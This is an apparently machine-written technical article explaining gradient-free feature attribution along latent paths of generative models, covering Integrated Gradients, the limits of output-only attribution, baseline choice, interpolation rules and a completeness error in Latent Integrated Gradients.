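# Gradient-free feature attribution using the latent spaces of generative models

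## Feature attribution, gradients and latent spaces

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output for one input. They score each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, by how much it contributed to that output. The best-known techniques calculate these scores from gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Gradient-free techniques do not use derivatives of the model being explained, written $f$.

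Some gradient-free techniques use a generative model, a network that produces new images, text or other data resembling the data it learned from. The network builds each image from a list of numbers called the latent code, and the set of possible codes is its latent space. A small step in this space usually changes the image in a plausible way. The techniques take a series of these steps, record the output of $f$ after each one, and add up the effects. There is no single standard algorithm, but researchers have published a small family of methods that share these parts under different names. "Gradient-free" means only that a method does not use the gradients of $f$. It may still differentiate the generative model, or a small network that imitates $f$, because the user has access to those.

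Feature attribution divides the credit for one output of a trained model among the parts of one input. The word "attribution" has other uses in the same literature. Training-data attribution traces an output back to the examples a model learned from. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, search for the training images that most influenced a generated picture. Model attribution identifies which generator made an image. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, do this with a small network that reaches 98.9% accuracy on a benchmark with 25 classes. Component attribution scores a model's neurons or layers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that feature, data and component attribution share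 most of their techniques.

### Gradients, and who can compute them

Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for the label "fireboat". A feature attribution assigns a value to every pixel. High values on the jets of water would suggest that the jets drove the decision, while high values on the harbour in the background would suggest that the classifier has learned to recognise harbours and may fail on a fireboat in open sea. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied attribution to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The values were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it.

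The gradient of $f$ at an input $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, one for each feature $i$. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which runs the input forward through the network, stores the intermediate values, and then applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all of them. A method that changes the numbers one at a time needs at least one evaluation for each.

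Backpropagation needs the network's weights and intermediate values. Someone who uses a hosted model sends an image to a company's server and gets back only a score, so they can't run backpropagation.

How much of a model an outsider can reach varies by arrangement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

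- Black-box access lets a user submit inputs and read outputs. Each evaluation of the model on one input is a query.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the forward pass, such as the activations of inner neurons.
- White-box access adds full gradients.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that each level of access includes the one before it. Outsiders who examine the leading systems often get only black-box access, so they cannot use a method that reads activations, even if it needs no gradients.

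Charnock and colleagues count the log-probabilities of a language model's output as grey-box information, and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats output probabilities the same way. This matters for attribution, which needs a number to explain. A hosted classifier that returns "fireboat, 0.9" provides that number in its ordinary output. If it returns only "fireboat", most small changes to the photograph will appear to have no effect.

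### Integrated Gradients

Even with white-box access, the gradient at the input is a poor attribution score. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets an attribution of zero even though it alone produced the output. The output of an image classifier can flatten in the same way at high confidence.

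Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients along the whole way from a reference input to the actual one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline, the reference input from which the change in output is measured. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, this point is the photograph at a fraction $\alpha$ of its brightness. The derivative under the integral is the sensitivity of $f$ to feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages this sensitivity over the line. The factor in front multiplies the average by the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input. With a black baseline, a pixel that is also black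 in the photograph therefore scores zero, regardless of how the model uses it.

In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average derivative is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which equals the rise in the output.

That agreement holds in general. The scores satisfy completeness:

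$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference in output, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a path. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, each of which needs its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness also provides a check on the approximation, because $m$ is too small if the scores do not add up to the difference in output.

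Completeness fixes only the total, however, and many sets of scores share the same total. The scores depend partly on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and on which the model's score is close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition or an all-zero vector for text. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the model's score for "elephant" drops to zero. Attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the tampering.

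The scores also generally depend on the path, although their sum does not. IG takes the straight line, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that completeness holds for any smooth path from baseline to input, provided that each feature's derivative is weighted by how fast that feature is moving at each point. A generative model can therefore supply the path. Gradients are still needed, because the outputs along a path determine the total change but not how to split it among features that move together.

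Realistic images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrays, called the data manifold, and a classifier is trained on examples on or near it. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when a test scrambles pixels, the score may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like the scrambled image. The same problem may affect a straight path through pixel space, most obviously when the baseline is another photograph and every intermediate point is a blend of the two, which is a reason to want another path.

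### Generators, encoders and latent codes

The generator $G$, also called the decoder, turns a latent code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. An encoder $E$ maps an existing image $x$ to a latent code. Passing $x$ through the encoder and then the generator gives a reconstruction, $G(E(x))$, which resembles the original but does not match it exactly. The main kinds of generative model differ in how they obtain the generator and encoder.

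A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns an encoder and a decoder together. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), the encoder returns the mean and standard deviation of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of codes for each image, rather than a single code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from one common Gaussian centred on zero. As a result, the codes of different images lie close together in the same region, and a code drawn at random from that region should decode to a plausible image.

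In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) describes the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN) as a contest between a generator and a separate discriminative network. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminative network tries to tell them from real ones. The basic design has no encoder. *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* (2023) notes that finding the code of a real photograph requires either training an extra encoder or optimising a code until its image matches the photograph. The optimisation usually differentiates $G$, which is compatible with black-box access to $f$.

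Diffusion models learn to remove noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) adds a little Gaussian noise to an image in each of 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the image remains, and trains a network to reverse the steps. The latents are the noisy images themselves, so they are as large as the original. Generation also adds random noise, so one starting point can lead to many images. A later sampling procedure, DDIM, removes this randomness, so the starting noise determines the image and serves as its latent code. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) approximately recovers the code of a real photograph by running DDIM backwards. Reversing all 250 steps left noise artifacts, but stopping after 249 gave much better reconstructions.

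### Interpolating between two codes

To interpolate between two images, a user encodes both, mixes the codes and decodes the mixture:

$$x_\alpha = G\big((1-\alpha)\,z_0 + \alpha\,z_1\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

When interpolation between the latent codes of two photographs works, each intermediate image looks real, and the sequence changes gradually from one photograph into the other. For example, a head might turn as the hair grows longer. Averaging two photographs of faces pixel by pixel instead produces a cross-fade, with two half-transparent faces on top of each other. The results differ because the decoder is nonlinear, so the image it produces from the average of two codes is not the average of the two images.

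Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, tested interpolation on images for which the correct result is known. Each image shows one 16-pixel line running outward from the centre at some angle. A correct interpolation between two images rotates the line from one angle to the other. Averaging their pixels instead produces two faint lines, which no image in the dataset contains.

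Berthelot and colleagues' results show that good interpolation can't be taken for granted. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to clean up corrupted images, often produced the pixel-style fade even though the mixing took place in latent space. A VAE gave realistic lines at every step, but their angles did not change smoothly or take a short route. The usual training objectives do not require smooth interpolation, and the researchers got much better results once they added a term that penalised recognisable mixtures.

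When Ho and colleagues used a diffusion model to interpolate between faces, pose, skin tone, hairstyle and expression varied smoothly, but eyewear did not. Interpolation is harder in latent diffusion models, which add and remove noise in the compressed code space of an autoencoder. *Interpolating between Images with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that mixing their noise-free codes directly "completely fails to generate reasonable images". Choosing the intermediate codes is therefore a design decision, and straight-line mixing is only one option.

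### Two roles for the generative model

One use of a generative model is to explain a different model. For example, a user might want to explain the hosted fireboat classifier and have a separate generator trained on photographs of boats. The user picks a baseline, finds latent codes for the baseline and the input, and decodes a series of codes between them, called a latent path. The user then sends each decoded image to the classifier, using one query per image. The user can inspect and differentiate the generator but has no access to the classifier's internals.

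The generative model can also be the model being explained. The features are then often the words of a prompt, and the output is a text or an image, which must first be converted to a number. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-probability that a language model assigns to a chosen continuation. Miglani and colleagues gave a model the prompt "David lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and scored the details in it against the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Their method swaps details in and out and compares the results, so it needs neither gradients nor a latent space. The city raised the probability of golf (a score of 1.08) and lowered that of hiking (−0.88). The man's name raised the probability of golf and lowered that of cooking, which they read as a possible sign of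 bias. For image generators, *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) cites a method called DAAM, which links the words of a prompt to the picture through the model's cross-attention, internal values that a black-box user cannot see.

The generative model's role therefore affects what a user can do with a given level of access. Black-box access to a classifier is enough to explain it by moving through the latent space of a separate generative model. But if the explained model is a hosted image generator that accepts only prompts, the user can access neither its gradients nor its latent codes, and so cannot move through its latent space.

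## Why outputs along a path do not determine feature scores

The outputs along a latent path show how $f$ changes between the baseline and the input. Feature attribution must also divide each change among the pixels, but the outputs do not contain enough information to do so.

### One integral per feature

Let $z(t)$ be a latent path, with $t$ running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and let $x(t) = G(z(t))$ be the decoded image at $t$. Suppose that the generator reproduces both endpoints exactly. When $t$ increases slightly, many pixels change at once, and each change may move the output. The chain rule adds up these effects:

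$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x(t)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x(t))\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}$$

In each term, the first factor is the sensitivity of $f$ to feature $i$ at that point of the path, and the second is the speed at which the feature is changing. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x(1)) - f(x(0)) = \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x(t))\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}\,dt$$

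The integral $A_i$ is the exact score of feature $i$ for this path. It reduces to the IG formula on a straight line through pixel space, where the speed is constant.

A good reason to treat the integral $A_i$ as the target is that it is the only rule for a fixed smooth path that meets a short list of conditions, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*. The scores must add up to the change in output and must not depend on how fast one travels along the path. The scores for a weighted sum of two models must equal the same weighted sum of their scores. A feature must score zero if its term in the chain rule is zero everywhere on the path. The score of feature $i$ may depend on $f$ only through that term, and must vary continuously with it. The proof also assumes that some model could have the same term as $f$ for feature $i$ and zero for every other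 feature, an assumption that may fail on a path that crosses itself.

A black-box user lacks the sensitivities but can obtain the speeds, either by differentiating the generator or by subtracting each decoded image from the next. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses such differences for paths that have no simple formula, and the error they add approaches zero as the steps shrink.

Suppose the user queries $f$ on decoded images $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_m$. Each step then gives one number:

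$$\delta_k = f(x_k) - f(x_{k-1}) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_{k-1})\,\Delta x_i$$

For a photograph made up of 150,528 numbers, one step along the path gives one equation with 150,528 unknown derivatives. Taking more steps doesn't help, because each one adds an equation but also a new point with its own unknown derivatives.

The changes $\delta_k$ also add up to $f(x_m) - f(x_0)$ for any number of steps, even one, because the intermediate outputs cancel. With IG, a sum that differs from this total indicates that the steps are too coarse. A method that only divides up the $\delta_k$ among the features always reaches the total, so completeness is no longer a useful check.

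### Two functions with the same outputs

A generator with one latent number and two output features is enough to show the problem. Let $G(z) = (z, z^2)$, with $z$ running from 0 to 1. The baseline is $(0, 0)$, the input is $(1, 1)$, and the path between them is a piece of a parabola. Now compare two models:

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(x) = x_1^3$$

On the path, $x_1 = z$ and $x_2 = z^2$, so both models return $z^3$ at every point. We cannot tell them apart by querying them on the path, no matter how many points we use.

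Their exact scores are quite different. For $x_1 x_2$, the derivatives on the path are $x_2 = z^2$ and $x_1 = z$, while the features move at speeds 1 and $2z$. The scores are therefore

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 z^2\,dz = \tfrac13, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 z \cdot 2z\,dz = \tfrac23$$

For $x_1^3$, the derivatives are $3z^2$ and 0, and the scores are $(1, 0)$. The second model ignores $x_2$ entirely.

The problem also arises on a straight path. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the outputs of $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^3$ differ, and IG gives them the scores $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(1, 0)$. But $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2$ have the same outputs on that line, and IG gives $x_1^2$ the scores $(1, 0)$ too. For $x_1 x_2$, the scores $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ are exact for the curved path and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ are exact for the straight one.

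The ambiguity has no limit. The expression $x_2 - x_1^2$ is zero everywhere on the parabola, so a model can contain any multiple of it without changing its outputs there:

$$f_c(x) = x_1^3 + c\,x_1\,(x_2 - x_1^2)$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives $x_1^3$, and $c = 1$ gives $x_1 x_2$. The exact scores are $(1 - \tfrac{2c}{3},\ \tfrac{2c}{3})$, so any two numbers that add up to 1 are the scores of some model with these outputs. For example, $c = 15$ gives $(-9, 10)$. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) warns of this kind of cancellation, in which large positive and negative scores add up to the correct total but give a misleading explanation.

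Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space. For any classifier and any target gradients, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface and has nearly the target gradients. After rescaling, the mean squared error in the gradients is at most $d/D$. For a 512-dimensional surface in a space of images with 150,528 values each, this bound is about 0.003.

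In their loan example, a bank scores applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. It then adds taxes paid as a feature, and every applicant pays exactly 40% of income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decisions. The weights become 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes. An outsider who submits only realistic applicants cannot distinguish the two models.

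Trained networks can also produce large feature scores on parts of the path where the output barely changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the straight path at the point where the output had made 90% of its rise. For the image classifier Inception-v3, that point came 28% of the way along, averaged over 2,500 photographs. The rest of the path accounted for a tenth of the change in output, yet its feature scores were about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the first part, so most of them must have cancelled out. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows the same pattern for a single image, where the output hardly changes over the last 70% of the path while the gradients remain large.

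The IG scores that output changes miss may be largely noise. Miglani and colleagues also removed pixels in the order of their scores and measured the effect on the output. Scores from the early part of the path ranked the pixels better than scores from the late part, and better than full IG. But an attribution method still has to divide the early change in output among the pixels, and the outputs alone do not show how.

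### Dividing each change by weights

Many methods do start from the output changes and then share them out. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, write the general form as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k} w_i\big(g^{(k)}\big)\,\delta_k, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $g^{(k)}$ is the gradient of $f$ at step $k$, and the weight $w_i$ is the fraction of that step's change assigned to feature $i$. The weights add up to 1, so the scores are complete however the weights are chosen. All the information about individual features comes from that choice.

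In this scheme, IG corresponds only approximately to weights proportional to $g_i$. IG's contribution from a step is $g_i\,\Delta x_i$, so the fraction it assigns to a feature also depends on how far that feature moved, and can be negative or greater than 1.

IDGI uses weights proportional to $g_i^2$. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) derive this rule by splitting each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. They discard the second part as noise because, to a first approximation, it leaves the output unchanged. They then move along the gradient just far enough to produce the observed change $\delta_k$, which gives feature $i$ the amount $g_i^2\,\delta_k / \sum_j g_j^2$. On the parabola, IDGI gives $x_1 x_2$ the scores $(0.36, 0.64)$ and $x_1^3$ the scores $(1, 0)$. It separates the two models because it uses their gradients. However, the scores of a sum of two models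 are no longer the sum of their scores, and a pixel that did not change during a step can still receive credit for that step.

Myana and colleagues' own weights are a softmax of the squared gradients:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour features with large gradients. As $\tau$ grows, the weights approach equality, and in the limit the rule uses no gradients and gives every pixel the same score. In tests, the scores identified influential pixels and located objects best at temperatures around 3, but the noise measure kept improving as the weights became more equal. A clean, stable map is therefore weak evidence that the scores reflect the model.

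Non-negative weights also prevent a feature from getting negative credit when the output rises during a step, even if that feature pulled the output down. The model $f_3$ above has exact scores $(-1, 2)$, but its output rises all along the path, so non-negative weights cannot produce the $-1$. Myana and colleagues tried giving each weight the sign of its gradient. The resulting scores overlapped better with the outlines of objects but did worse in tests that removed or inserted pixels to check their effect on the output. Signed weights also need not add up to 1, so they do not guarantee completeness.

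### A rule that needs no gradients

A black-box user might replace the gradients with something visible, such as how much each feature changed during the step:

$$w_i = \frac{|\Delta x_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta x_j|}$$

On the parabola the features move at speeds 1 and $2z$, so the first feature's fraction is $1/(1+2z)$. The output of either model changes at the rate $3z^2$, and the first score is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{3z^2}{1+2z}\,dz = \tfrac38 \ln 3 \approx 0.41$$

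The second feature gets the remaining 0.59. The rule uses only the outputs of $f$ on the path, so it returns the same scores for both models.

| Rule | Scores for $x_1 x_2$ | Scores for $x_1^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, on the decoded path | (0.33, 0.67) | (1, 0) |
| IG, on the straight line | (0.50, 0.50) | (1, 0) |
| IDGI, on the decoded path | (0.36, 0.64) | (1, 0) |
| Equal weights | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
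| Weights from feature changes | (0.41, 0.59) | (0.41, 0.59) |

The scores in the last row are complete but wrong for both models. The error is modest for $x_1 x_2$, but for $x_1^3$ the rule gives more than half of the credit to a feature the model never uses.

Any fixed rule that uses only the decoded images and their outputs must give the two models the same scores, because these data are identical for both. The correct first score is $\tfrac13$ for one model and 1 for the other, so even the best compromise, $\tfrac23$, is off by $\tfrac13$ for each.

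The rule works for some models, such as $x_1 + x_2$, where it returns the exact scores $(1, 1)$ because the model is equally sensitive to both features. The rule assumes equal sensitivity in place of the missing gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type depends on choosing such an assumption, and that users should report it along with the scores. The assumption is hard to defend here, since users usually want to find out how sensitivity differs between features.

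The failure would be hard to notice in a picture. Suppose a latent path leads from a cargo ship to a fireboat, and along the way jets of water appear and the harbour behind them darkens. The rule will highlight both areas whether the classifier uses only the jets or only the harbour. The map shows where the generator changed the image, and it looks plausible because those changes are realistic.

### Three ways to get the missing information

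One remedy is to query inputs off the path and estimate the gradients from the results. At the midpoint of the parabola, $(0.5, 0.25)$, both models return 0.125. Raising only the second feature to 0.26 increases $x_1 x_2$ to 0.130 but does not change $x_1^3$, so one extra query distinguishes the models. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) estimates gradients from random perturbations around each point of a straight path and adds them up as IG does.

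The extra queries take time or money, and they partly defeat the purpose of the generator, which is to keep queries realistic, because the missing derivatives describe changes that the generator does not make. Exploring more of the latent space helps only partly. With 512 latent numbers, measuring how the output responds to each one gives 512 equations at each image for 150,528 unknown derivatives.

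A user could also change the features one at a time, so that each change in output has only one possible cause. That takes at least one query per feature, and the scores depend on the order of the changes. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that some of the partly changed images may be far from the training data.

Another remedy is to fit a proxy network, a small differentiable model that imitates $f$ near the input, and use its gradients. A proxy trained only on images on the parabola could learn $x_1 x_2$, $x_1^3$ or any other $f_c$, since all of them fit perfectly. The scores would then depend on the proxy's design and training. Queries from elsewhere in the latent space narrow the choice, but if they all lie on the generator's surface, they don't determine the gradients perpendicular to it.

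The remaining option is to score something other than input features. In the toy example, a user could attribute the output to the latent number $z$, which correctly gets a score of 1 for both models because they respond to $z$ in the same way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) offer some support for asking a different question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that complete and linear methods, including IG, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, and they find that repeated evaluations aimed at one specific question can do better.

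With several latent numbers, the user can vary one at a time and still query only images that the generator produces. If all the numbers change together along a path, the scores are ambiguous again, though there are far fewer of them. The scores are also coarser. If one latent number controls both the jets and the darkness of the harbour, the user cannot tell from its score which of the two the classifier used.

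## Building a path through latent space

A user with white-box access can decide how to divide the credit by calculating the true gradient of $f$ at every image on a latent path. Several published methods do this. They are not gradient-free, but they help show what a latent path contributes because they need no assumptions about missing gradients. Most also construct the path without using $f$, so a black-box user could construct the same path.

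The methods differ in how they find the latent codes, which baseline they start from and how they move from one code to the other.

### From an image to its code

With a VAE, one pass through the encoder gives the code, but with a GAN the user usually has to search for one. Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, in *medXGAN*, do this to explain classifiers that detect tumours in brain scans and COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their generator takes two codes, $z_1$ for the patient's anatomy and $z_2$ for signs of disease. For a scan $x$, they use gradient descent to find the codes that minimise

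$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(G(z_1,z_2),\,x\big) + \mathrm{BCE}\big(f(G(z_1,z_2)),\,f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the reconstruction and those of the scan. The second is a cross-entropy that keeps the classifier's output on the reconstruction close to its output on the scan. Gradient descent on the second term needs the gradients of $f$, so a user with only black-box access to $f$ would have to drop this term or minimise it another way.

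When Dravid and colleagues repeated the search from random starting points, the codes were nearly the same each time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.965 for the brain scans and 0.994 for the X-rays. Unusual scans, such as heavily zoomed-in ones, gave poor reconstructions.

Even a good reconstruction differs slightly from the input, and $f$ may return a different output for it. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim et al., 2026) therefore replaces the first and last decoded images with the original baseline and input. The path then has the right endpoints, but its first and last steps also include the reconstruction error.

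### Choosing a baseline

The usual baseline for images is black. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested how much this choice matters, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet18. The test measure, DiffID, uses a ranking of the pixels by their scores. One run reveals the pixels in that order, and another removes them in the same order. DiffID is the classifier's average confidence during the first run minus its average during the second. If the ranking is good, confidence rises early in the first run and falls early in the second, so higher values are better.

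Ordinary IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with a uniform image of the average colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Part of this gain may come from the test, since a baseline that resembles the filler used for removed pixels could have an advantage. Guided IG, which follows a different path through pixel space, instead did best with the average colour (0.332) and scored 0.288 with the blurred copy.

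Blank baselines are harder to use in latent space because a VAE trained on photographs cannot reproduce a purely black or white image. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2024) adds black and white images to the VAE's training data so that paths can start from black. A black image is still not a realistic photograph, so the early part of the path has to move from unrealistic to realistic images under any interpolation rule.

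An average baseline can also be an average of latent codes. For a generator whose codes follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, this average is the all-zero code. The image generated from this code may look natural, but the user still needs to check that $f$ gives it a low score. Alternatively, the user can draw many baselines from the data and average the resulting attributions. *IG2* (2024) objects that baselines drawn in this way are unrelated to the particular input.

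A counterfactual baseline is a version of the input altered so that $f$ classifies it differently. Dravid and colleagues produce one by setting $z_2$ to zero, which keeps the patient's anatomy and removes the signs of disease. The scores then explain why the classifier responded to this scan and not to a healthy scan of the same patient. This comparison is often more useful to a doctor, but it can hide part of what the classifier uses. For example, if the counterfactual for the fireboat photograph removes the jets of water and leaves the harbour unchanged along the whole path, the harbour pixels will score zero, even though the classifier may rely on them.

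Finding a counterfactual normally involves $f$. For example, Dravid and colleagues train their generator with an objective that includes a term rewarding images the classifier assigns to the intended class, and the gradient of this term passes through the classifier. Their brain-scan classifier assigned the intended label to 99.2% of generated scans, but the correct label to only 85.2% of real ones. The generated signs of disease therefore reflect how the classifier identifies disease, including its mistakes.

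### Linear, spherical and geodesic interpolation

Linear interpolation moves from the baseline's code $z_0$ to the input's code $z_1$ in a straight line, $z(t) = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$. A possible problem is the length of the intermediate codes. A random code made up of 512 independent standard Gaussian numbers almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. The point halfway between two such codes has a length of only about 16, so the generator receives a code unlike the ones it saw in training. Spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc:

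$$z(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two codes. If both codes have the same length, every code on the arc has that length too. The formula does not work when one of the codes is zero, because the angle is then undefined.

The advantage is less clear for codes from an encoder. Kim and colleagues compared the linear and arc rules for several VAEs, datasets and classifiers and found no consistent difference. Switching to the arc lowered DiffID from 0.464 to 0.457 for pet photographs and ResNet18, but other combinations improved slightly. They kept the linear rule because it is simpler.

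Geodesic interpolation looks for the shortest path on the surface of images that the generator can produce. Zaher and colleagues measure the length of a path by how far the decoded image moves:

$$L = \int_0^1 \big\| J_G(z(t))\,z'(t) \big\|\,dt$$

The Jacobian $J_G$ contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every latent number, so $J_G z'$ is the rate at which the pixels change. For a path of $m$ steps with fixed endpoints, it is easier to minimise the energy

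$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{m}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big\| G(z_k) - G(z_{k-1}) \big\|^2$$

Because the differences are squared, one large jump adds more to the energy than several small ones, so the images end up evenly spaced. The user adjusts the intermediate codes until the energy stops falling. This requires derivatives of $G$ but not of $f$.

A small example shows how the rules can differ. Suppose the generator maps a radius and an angle to a point, $G(r, \varphi) = (r\cos\varphi,\ r\sin\varphi)$, and the path runs from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Linear interpolation keeps the radius at 1 and changes the angle, which gives a quarter circle of length 1.57. The geodesic is the straight line between the two points, of length 1.41, because this generator can produce every point on that line. For the model $x_1 x_2$, the exact scores are about $(-0.79, 0.79)$ on the quarter circle and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ on the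 straight line. Both pairs sum to zero, the change in output.

The example also shows that a geodesic is the shortest path in pixel space that the generator can produce. If the generator could produce every blend of two photographs, the geodesic would be the same cross-fade that IG uses. The images along a geodesic are therefore realistic only to the extent that the generator can't produce unrealistic ones.

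### The completeness error in Latent Integrated Gradients

On the straight path of IG, each feature changes at a constant speed, so its score is its total change multiplied by its average gradient. Dravid and colleagues keep this form for Latent Integrated Gradients (LIG), their 2022 method for paths in latent space:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_i = \big[G_i(z_1, z_2) - G_i(z_1, 0)\big] \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(G(z_1, \alpha z_2)\big)\,d\alpha$$

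*Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) restates the formula with a sum in place of the integral and the same difference between endpoints in front.

The codes lie on a straight line, but the decoded images generally do not, so the features change at varying rates along the path. The formula ignores this, so its scores need not add up to the change in output. In the earlier example of the model $x_1 x_2$ on the parabola $(z, z^2)$, the derivatives are $z^2$ and $z$, which average $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$. Both features rise by 1, so the scores are $(\tfrac13, \tfrac12)$. They add up to $\tfrac56$, although the output rises by 1. The exact scores are $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$.

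The error in each score has a simple form. Write $s_i(t)$ for the sensitivity of $f$ to feature $i$ and $v_i(t)$ for the speed at which that feature changes. Then

$$A_i - \mathrm{LIG}_i = \int_0^1 s_i v_i\,dt - \int_0^1 s_i\,dt \int_0^1 v_i\,dt$$

This is the covariance of sensitivity and speed along the path. In the example, the model is most sensitive to $x_2$ near the end of the path, where $x_2$ also moves fastest, so LIG gives it too little credit. LIG also gives zero credit to any feature that returns to its starting value, even if its changes along the way had a lasting effect on the output.

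Unlike exact path scores, the LIG scores also depend on how fast one travels along the path. If $z = t^2$, the path passes through the same images in the same order, but the average derivatives become $\tfrac15$ and $\tfrac13$, and the total falls to $\tfrac{8}{15}$.

The remedy is to multiply each gradient by the change that takes place at that step, and only then add up:

$$A_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_{k-1})\,\big(x_{k,i} - x_{k-1,i}\big)$$

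On the parabola, ten equal steps in $z$ give $(0.285, 0.615)$, which adds up to 0.90, and a hundred steps give a total of 0.99. If we average the gradients at the two ends of each step, ten steps give $(0.335, 0.665)$, which adds up to 1. For LIG, more steps only bring the total closer to $\tfrac56$.

Kim and colleagues use the step-by-step sum, as do Zhang and colleagues in their work on transport geodesics. On photographs of birds, Zhang and colleagues' total was off by 19.3% of the change in output with 10 steps, 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200. Dravid and colleagues do not report such a check, so the size of the error for their scans is unclear. It would be small if each pixel changed at a nearly constant speed along the path.

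### Where each method needs the gradients of $f$

The main gradient-based methods combine these baselines and paths differently. Enhanced Integrated Gradients (EIG; Jha et al., 2020) interpolates linearly in the latent space of a VAE. Manifold Integrated Gradients (MIG; Zaher et al.) replaces the line with a geodesic. MA-GIG (Kim et al.) uses the gradients of $f$ to steer the path. Zhang et al. take the path from a model that turns noise into images.

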